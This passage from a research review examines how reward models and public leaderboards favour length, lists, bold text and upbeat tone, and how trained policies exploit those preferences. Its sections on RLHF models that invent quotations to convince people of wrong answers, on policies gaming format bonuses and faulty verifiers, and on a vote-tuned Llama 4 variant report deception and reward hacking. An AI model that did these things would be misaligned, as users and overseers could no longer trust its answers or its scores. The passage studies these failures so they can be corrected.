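A paired test shows that a grader would reward a feature. Whether a policy would learn to exploit it depends partly on the size of the reward, which a win rate doesn't measure. Suppose two reward models each score the structured version higher in 90% of pairs, but the typical margin is 0.05 for one and 2 for the other. If a policy starts with even odds of using structure and is trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the first reward model would move the odds to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of structure. The second would in theory move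 them to nearly 500 million to 1.

The effect of a reward bias also depends on the policy's existing habits. A model that already formats every answer gains nothing from a formatting bias, and one that never writes "correct code" above its programs may not learn that doing so raises its reward. The policy may also find a bias that no researcher thought to test. There are probably many, since *reWordBench* reports that changes that preserve meaning can push the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance.

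Reber and colleagues say they don't know how the sensitivities they measure would carry over to a trained model, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance as poorly understood. Liu and colleagues, however, report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with how well policies perform after PPO training. That would make the benchmark useful for choosing between reward models, although a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them.

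*R-Align* (2026) shows that benchmark scores can badly fail to predict how well a reward model works in training. It compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and that had similar scores on three widely used benchmarks. Policies trained with each model earned steadily rising rewards, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. The one trained with Qwen3-14B didn't collapse in this way. None of the three benchmarks crosses style with correctness as RM-Bench does, so a paired test might have given some warning.

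## Training experiments: what models learn from rewards that favour form

Researchers have to train a policy to find out whether it learns to write more lists when its grader scores them higher. Zhang and colleagues did this, measuring bold text and lists in preference data, in reward models trained on such data, and in the policies trained on the resulting rewards.

### From the data to the reward model

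In about 50,000 comparisons by users of LMArena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In about 170,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers with a reference set, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239, a difference of 36%. Bold text and lists were also more common in the preferred answers in both datasets.

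Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4's preferences as typically stronger than people's, but exclamation marks are an exception. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the answers people preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected, a wider gap than GPT-4's 23.3% and 21.8%. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. The preferred answers in that dataset were only 13% longer than the rejected ones and had slightly fewer exclamation marks, so asking a judge about specific qualities may reduce the influence of appearance.

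For each pattern, the researchers also took 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and asked a range of graders to compare the two versions. A tie counted as half a win, so a grader indifferent to the pattern would score 50%.

| Grader | Prefers the version with bold text | Prefers the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |
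| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% |

GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie, preferred the list in 44.5% and preferred the plain version in 2.5%. With ties counted as half, those figures imply a 71% preference for lists, rather than the 75.8% given in the paper's summary. The model often judged that a list made no difference, but almost never that it made the answer worse. Some of the preference for lists could be reasonable, since a list without its markers may be harder to read. That explanation is weaker for bold text, because removing the bold leaves every word and line break in place.

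A preference for bold text can also outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two answers correctly calculate the length of a 60-metre building's shadow when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the second answer, which used more formal notation, but switched to the first when the researchers put parts of it in bold. Both answers give 148.51 metres, so the example shows that bold text can outweigh a small difference in rigour, but not that it can outweigh an error.

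The researchers trained reward models from the eight-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 3 to see how little biased data could create a preference. They started with UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different scores and deleted all samples containing the pattern. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

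| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Adding list-favouring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The data had 71,600 pairs before the researchers deleted any, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The first 100 or so of these produced most of the increase.

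Deleting the formatted answers made it easier for the added pairs to influence the reward models, because the remaining data had no lists and so no other pair could contradict the added ones. A few hundred extra pairs would probably matter less in a dataset with lists in both preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also made the test pairs in the same way as the added pairs, so the test closely resembled the training.

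But untampered data can produce a stronger preference. When the researchers left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback, the reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### From the reward model to the policy

Best-of-n sampling alone increased formatting in the answers that users would see. With a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting also increased with the reward model trained on no biased pairs, perhaps because answers with lists were also longer or better in other ways.

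Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods, using the reward model biased towards both patterns. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold text. In offline DPO, this starting model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. In iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three sets of 20,000, and the updated policy wrote the answers for each new set. In PPO, the reward model scored the current policy's answers throughout training.

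The table shows the share of answers with each pattern, along with results on three tests of correctness. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematical problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
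| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

The two methods that used fresh answers increased bold text much more than offline DPO did, and a simple calculation suggests why. A reward model can favour bold text only if some of the answers it compares contain it. At a rate of 0.37%, the chance that at least one of five answers is bold is

1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵ ≈ 1.8%

Offline DPO therefore had almost no pairs from which to learn the preference. Once training has raised the rate to 4.2%, the chance in a new batch is about 19%, and at 26.9% it is about 79%, so each round produces more of these pairs for the next round to learn from.

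At least one of five answers would have a list 79% of the time, so lists were common enough for offline DPO to learn from immediately. This fits the results, in which iterative DPO produced more than six times as much bold text as offline DPO but only about a quarter more lists. The calculation treats all prompts as equally likely to produce bold text, which they surely aren't, but the feedback works the same way if they differ.

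Besides using fresh answers, iterative DPO reset the reference model after each round. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from this model, so after a reset the policy could shift by the same amount again with no extra penalty. The amplification described in the theoretical argument could therefore compound over three rounds. The amount of data mattered less, since one round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000.

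The extra formatting had little effect on correctness. HumanEval scores changed by one task out of 164 in either direction, and MATH scores by less than two points. PPO lowered the GSM8K score by 3.3 points, but a public PPO model from the same starting point, trained with a different reward model built without the injected pairs, lost 2.8 points, so the PPO recipe is a likelier cause than the bias. That public model used lists in 57.4% of its answers, and a public iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5%, so preference training can increase formatting this much without deliberately biased data.

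Meanwhile, the score on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% after three rounds of iterative DPO. This version of the benchmark corrects for length but not for bold text or lists, which its judge favours. Part of the gain could be real, since mathematics and programming are a small part of what a chat model does, but the benchmark can't show how much.

All of these policies have eight billion parameters and date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train a 70-billion-parameter model. A more capable policy might write correct, formatted answers more often, and formatting would then spread with even less effect on correctness. It might also find the biases faster.

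### Formats that nobody asked for

A reward model can learn to favour a layout that no rater preferred. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model can add, say, 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and 1 to the reward of every answer to another without changing its predictions of which answers raters prefer.

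A reward model scores the prompt and the answer together. If every answer to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, the model can attach the extra 5 to the format instead of the request. This becomes a problem during training, when the policy writes an academic paper in reply to a request for something else and still gets the extra 5. The extra amount would be harmless if it depended only on the prompt.

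Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this with 50,000 prompts and answers covering 20 formats, using a reward model built on Llama-2-7B. One prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The reward model ranked a technology article first, at −3.01, just ahead of the advertisement at −3.15. When another prompt asked for a journal entry about the stars, it ranked the technology article last of five. The bias can therefore change a ranking when the scores are close, but it doesn't always.

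The researchers began the work because they had noticed, while building commercial products, that trained models drifted towards one format whatever the prompt requested. They don't report how often this happened. For technical answers, the likely risk is a reward model trained on data in which nearly every answer to a "how do I" question has numbered steps and other answers are plain text. Whether it would then score five steps above the one-line Git command depends on those levels, which the raters' choices don't determine.

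### How much of the reward came from length

Researchers studied length before they looked closely at lists and bold text. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack has upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD has conversations with a better and a worse answer, both generated automatically by prompting.

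To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the total gain came from writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

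The WebGPT figure is probably too low. Answers before and after training differed so much in length that few groups of similar-length answers contained both, which left little to compare. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the share of the gain not due to length rose, but only to 15.1%.

On Stack, the only technical dataset, more than half the gain in reward came from something other than longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest this is because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, which left the policy little room to lengthen them, and because technical questions may depend more on content.

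They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length L:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Policies trained with a reward that contained no information about quality beat the starting models in 56% of AI judges' comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with reward models learned from tens of thousands of preferences did about as well, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

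Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, the judges preferred it to a normal answer only 48% of the time, although it was longer than the answers from the length-trained policy. Training for length seems to have changed the content of the policy's answers too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy had to add description instead.

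The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length correlated strongly with reward, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models had trouble learning most pairs, and in the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer answer was mostly the one labelled as better. Their confident errors were usually on pairs where the shorter answer was labelled as better.

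Removing the imbalance from the data affected WebGPT and Stack very differently. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides a preference for length. On Stack, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. This technical dataset therefore did contain information about quality, which the imbalance had obscured.

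These percentages describe the reward models of 2023. Later tests of newer models have had mixed results. Reber and colleagues found smaller effects of length once they controlled for side effects of rewriting, and Fein and colleagues found four models that scored padded correct solutions lower.

### When people approve more wrong answers

The studies described so far evaluated trained models with automatic tests or AI judges, so they don't show whether the models would also fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training Ouyang and colleagues used.

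For question answering, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to competition-style problems, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

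Then 35 people had up to three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students experienced in Python had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

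| | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people's overall error rate on questions increased from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

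Nine of the ten programmers made more errors when checking the trained model's code, although they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. People used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The reward appears to be the cause, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

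The trained question-answering model learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. It defended one position throughout, while the starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one example, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, which made its argument seem thorough without headings or lists, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

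Training had the opposite effect on programs. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training, so people found them harder to read and relied on their own tests instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed one of the evaluator's early on. A neat layout would have helped people find the error. Training favours whatever gets an answer past the check in use, so it rewards neatness only when that check is based on appearance.

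### Paying a bonus for format

Training can reward form even when a program checks the answer, because developers often add a small bonus for format, partly so that the program can find the answer. The format is usually a box around the result or a set of tags, which need not look like numbered steps to a reader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats such rewards as helper terms that should stay small, and warns that a model may learn the template instead of the task.

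Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let f be 1 if it has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. A developer could add the bonus or make it conditional on correctness:

- additive: R = c + 0.1f
- gated: R = c(1 + 0.1f)

The two rewards differ only for a wrong answer in the right format, which earns 0.1 from the first and nothing from the second. That looks too small to matter beside the full point for a correct answer, but GRPO doesn't use the reward directly. It has the policy write a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of the group:

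advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The policy becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages in every group on a similar scale.

If a group contains four wrong answers, two of them formatted, the additive rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The formatted answers get an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1 and the plain ones get −1. The advantages would also be +1 and −1 if two answers were correct and none were formatted, giving rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. In this group, the 0.1 format bonus therefore pushes the policy as hard as correctness would. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion.

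Other groups give different results:

| Group of four answers | Additive bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two formatted | Formatted +1, plain −1 | All 0 |
| One right and plain, three wrong, two of those formatted | Right +1.72, wrong and formatted −0.49, wrong and plain −0.74 | Right +1.73, wrong −0.58 |
| All right, two formatted | Formatted +1, plain −1 | Formatted +1, plain −1 |

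Under the additive bonus, one correct answer in a group is enough to restore the right order, so the danger is greatest on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Groups in which every attempt is wrong can make up most of a training run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that made eight attempts at each hard competition problem. In roughly 70% of its training steps, every attempt was wrong and the model learned nothing. An additive format bonus would have taught it only format in those steps. Such a bonus is still attractive, because a model that gets no reward at all can't begin to improve.

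The last row of the table shows that when every answer is right, the gated bonus also penalises a plain correct answer as much as a wrong one. Gating stops the bonus from rewarding wrong answers that look right, but on easy problems the bonus still pushes the policy to format everything. If f stood for numbered steps, a correct one-line Git command would score lower than the same command in five steps. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would help, because the advantages for format would then be ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 for correctness.

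### What happened in practice

According to Verma, people who train models this way commonly complain that the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy is zero. The book has no log of such a run. The case it does document is an agent with four billion parameters that answered questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward combined a correctness score with a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and deducted points for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

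The training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong output. Verma doubled the permitted length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the length limit wasn't the underlying problem. Only the deduction for malformed commands resembles a format reward, so this run shows additive rewards failing and is only indirect evidence about format. The accuracy figures are less certain if they come from the project's early evaluations, which used about 36 questions per dataset.

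The fix was to multiply the other reward terms by a number that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises smoothly with correctness. In a later comparison, a version without this gate kept training but performed worse. Verma warns that a gate can't help when nearly every answer is wrong, because the extra terms then never count. A model at that stage first needs partial credit or more supervised fine-tuning.

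*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports the closest controlled comparison. Its developers trained a medical research agent once with format added to the reward regardless of correctness, and once with format counting only for correct answers. With the additive reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear upward trend, even though format was a small part of the total. With the gated reward, both scores rose. These results match the prediction from the GRPO example, but they come from one comparison on one task.

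A format reward given even to wrong answers can still be useful when the format is a step towards being right, as it is with working code but not with headings. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) reports training a model to turn written problems into programs, with a format reward for code that is valid and runs. Accuracy was 34.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone, 41.7% after training on correctness alone, and 48.5% when format made up half the total reward weight. The researchers' preferred setting, which gave format less weight, did better than all of these. At the half weighting they saw signs of gaming, where the model wrote simple programs that ran but didn't solve the problem. That weighting still beat having no format reward, presumably because a program has to run to be correct.

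The value of a gate also depends on how easily a policy can cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness reward with a second reward from a model that judged how closely the output resembled human work. Whether the two were added or multiplied made little difference when the task was fixing bugs, but it made a large difference on a number puzzle solved in code, where the policy could easily fool the program that checked its answers. When the rewards were added, solutions that cheated still earned points after the second model had detected them, while multiplying reduced their reward to zero.

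A gated format bonus also depends on an accurate measure of correctness. Researchers have found that language models acting as graders sometimes reward answers that only announce a solution. Faulty checking programs can be just as damaging. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against an imperfect checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before this training began, 56.2% of the policy's accepted answers already exploited the checker. Even so, in an experiment like this one, a gated format bonus would have gone almost entirely to wrong answers.

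## Public votes on released models and developers' formatting rules

Researchers trained the policies in these experiments for the purpose, and most had seven or eight billion parameters. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chat model with a different reward, but they can look at how people vote on its answers. The best-known record of such votes is LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Voters don't know which models they are comparing. Developers advertise their places in the resulting ranking, so they benefit if a layout wins votes.

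### Separating a model's style from its strength

Arena's ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, except that it scores each model instead of each answer. If β is a model's score, the chance that model A beats model B is sigmoid(β_A − β_B). A model can get a high β by winning votes with long, tidy answers or with correct ones.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the formula:

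P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of one of these differences in voters' choices. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the β and γ values together, so the β values estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

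To calculate a z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total. If answer A has a tokens and answer B has b, the length term starts as

(a − b)/(a + b)

In the post's example, a gap of 20 tokens between answers of 500 and 520 tokens gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. The same gap between answers of 20 and 40 tokens gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The higher value reflects how much more noticeable the gap is between short answers. A further normalisation puts the four features on a common scale.

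The ratio works less well for headings. If one answer has no headings, the result is 1 whether the other has one or a dozen, so the formula can't distinguish a useful heading from too many.

When a strong model uses many headings, simply counting the features of winning answers can make headings look popular. Giving each model its own score, β, avoids this because β can account for the strong model's wins. The γ for headings then depends on whether models do better than usual in comparisons where they use more headings than usual.

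Chen, Chiang and two colleagues repeated the exercise in April 2025, adding terms for emojis and tone, and published the results in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* The table gives the weights from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, formatting terms only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
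| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length affects votes far more than formatting does, and LMSYS calls the formatting effects second order. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. An answer one standard deviation higher in all three of lists, headings and bold text wins less than 52% of the time.

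The first column shows that the weight for lists was more than three times as large when LMSYS left out length, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Adding the formatting terms hardly changed the weight for length, which was 0.267 without them. Much of the apparent preference for lists on Arena therefore seems to be a preference for longer answers.

This is hard to reconcile with the 19-point advantage for structured formatting that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena data, also with length held constant. They did not give each model its own score, so part of that advantage may come from strong models that format heavily. They also left out mathematics and coding, and compared structured with unstructured answers broadly instead of counting formatting marks. I would not treat either figure as the size of formatting's effect on voters.

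A minor effect on votes could still be noticeable after training. If a reward model learned exactly the 2025 weights, and a policy were trained on it with the earlier examples' KL coefficient of 0.1, one unit of extra length would multiply an answer's odds by about 11. Adding one unit of each kind of formatting would multiply them by about 1.9, so formatting would spread, but much more slowly than length.

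### What the correction may remove

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and gives worked reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better. Suppose voters care only about correctness, and a model solves 80% of problems when it writes out its working and 60% when it doesn't. Its longer answers will win more often, and the regression will wrongly attribute those wins to length and lower the score of any model that always writes out its working.

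The corrected ranking is therefore not a ranking by correctness. It shows how far a model's position depends on features that may or may not have deserved the votes. LMSYS reported these changes for August 2024, and the models have long since been replaced by newer ones:

| Rank on Arena | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
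| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before correction, and with both corrections they ranked 4th, 6th, 11th and 18th. The two small models fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their presentation had been winning them votes. On a subset of harder questions, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place.

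Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though length has the larger weight. A model's rank depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' and how much voters care about style. Where scores are close together, a small change can move a model several places.

Chen and colleagues found that tone mattered too. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the models' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. These win rates don't control for length or model strength, but positive tones kept a positive weight in the regression that did. Emojis had almost no weight (−0.004). The preference for positive tones is a little worrying for technical questions, since a plain warning that a command deletes files is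 likely to count as neutral or negative.

### A second set of votes

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers a second model's answer to compare with the first. This is closer to ordinary use than a one-off contest because users compare answers during their own conversations.

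An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The style-controlled regression also found that users favoured heavier Markdown formatting. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

Scale AI also considered how long each answer took to load and found that users preferred slower answers. The researchers suggest that people may take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking carefully. If so, something outside the text can make an answer look thorough. They add that an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the result.

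Correcting for loading time poses the same difficulty as correcting for length, because a model that works through a problem before answering takes longer. Claude Opus 4.1 was available with and without this extended thinking, and both versions ranked 2nd before any correction. After a correction for loading time alone, the ordinary version ranked 4th and the thinking version 7th. The thinking version's larger drop is fair if voters were impressed by the wait, but unfair if thinking improved the answers. Thinking did help on the harder prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

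Coding made up 12.4% of Scale AI's prompts and reasoning 4%. Nearly nine in ten users had been to college, but most of their questions needed no more than a school or undergraduate education. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a programmer with a broken build would prefer the longer answer.

### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as one reason for using Bradley-Terry, which is easy to extend with extra features, and LMArena has published the ranking code so that others can rerun the calculations. But Arena doesn't apply the correction everywhere. In August 2025 it noticed that style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it went back to the ordinary formula for that ranking while it studied the difference. A correction estimated on general chat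 may therefore be wrong for other kinds of question, quite possibly including programming.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, much as Scale AI does. These brought longer and harder prompts and more coding, along with two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. The second bias could involve style, since a user who has been reading one company's models may prefer an answer laid out in the same way, but Arena doesn't attribute it to any particular cause.

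Arena has also started to replace some voters with a reward model trained on millions of votes. It uses the model to score new models before enough people have voted on them. This service, AutoEval, launched on July 30, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). In a test on models released after April 2026, the reward model's rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. It also predicted individual votes 8 to 10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5.

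That is impressive prediction, and it is what Bradley-Terry training is supposed to achieve. A reward model that reproduces votes this well has presumably learned whatever voters like about length and layout. Arena applies the same ranking method to the automatic votes as to the human ones, so it can correct for style afterwards. A developer who trained a policy directly on a similar reward model would have no such correction unless they added one.

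### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, and a version of it immediately ranked second on Arena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, Meta highlighted the score of 1417 in its press release, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The model on Arena differed from the one that people could download. Meta described it in small print as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. In a public statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to appeal to human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental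 model's comparisons for inspection, promised to tighten its policy and added the public version to the site.

By April 12 the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models above it. The Decoder cautions that the scores were often very close, so a drop of thirty places may overstate the difference in votes. But the public version also tied for last among 13 models in Scale AI's ranking that September.

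Meta told TechCrunch, in a statement that AINews quotes in part, that it often tries out different variants and had tuned this one for chat. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported in January 2026.

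The case is good evidence that a developer can gain a great deal by tuning a model for votes. It is often cited as proof that style wins votes, and the experimental version did fall in rank when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone together. But nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions. The experimental model may have been better at conversation in ways that users were right to like, and neither Meta nor Arena has separated that from the effects of length, cheerfulness or formatting.

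Arena's current policy would prevent this from happening again in the same form. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the ranking includes only models that are generally available to the public. Since September 2025, if voters tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena has also marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer can still tune the public version for votes, and users then get that style too.

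### Telling a model how to format

Developers also influence formatting with written instructions, which can work against habits a model learned in training. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic told the models to write explanations and technical documentation in prose, and to use bullet points or numbered lists only if the user asked for them. It also told them to answer very simple questions briefly and complex ones thoroughly.

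The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, was less definite about length. Published in May 2024, it called for thorough, detailed answers and code that runs as it stands, but also for avoiding redundant text because it wastes the user's time and the developer's money. For the Git question, the first instruction could justify five steps and the second could justify one line.

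A published rule shows what a developer wants but doesn't establish how its models behave. Anthropic probably wrote such a firm rule against lists because its models overused them, but this is a guess. Measuring the rule's effect would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the instruction, counting the lists and checking whether the answers were still right. The last check matters because a ban on numbered steps could easily do harm in a procedure such as redoing a faulty commit, where doing the steps out of order could lose the user's work.

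Scale AI's votes come closer to showing the effect of a formatting rule, though by accident. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models, from the December 2024 version of o1 onward, avoid Markdown when other companies' software calls them, unless the developer turns it back on. Scale AI used the raw output of two later reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and noticed that they formatted inconsistently and tended to rank low. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th and improved o4-mini's score. Correcting for length and loading time as well returned o3 to 9th.

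OpenAI's default makes sense for software that can't display Markdown, where headings appear as rows of hash signs. On a site that does display it, o3 probably got fewer votes because of this default, though its answers were no less correct. Scale AI didn't run o3 with formatting switched on, which would have shown how many votes it lost.

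## Trials of methods that separate form from correctness

Style control adjusts a leaderboard after people have voted, but a developer training a policy needs the adjustment in the reward itself. Researchers have tried changing the training data, redesigning the reward model, and modifying reward models after training.

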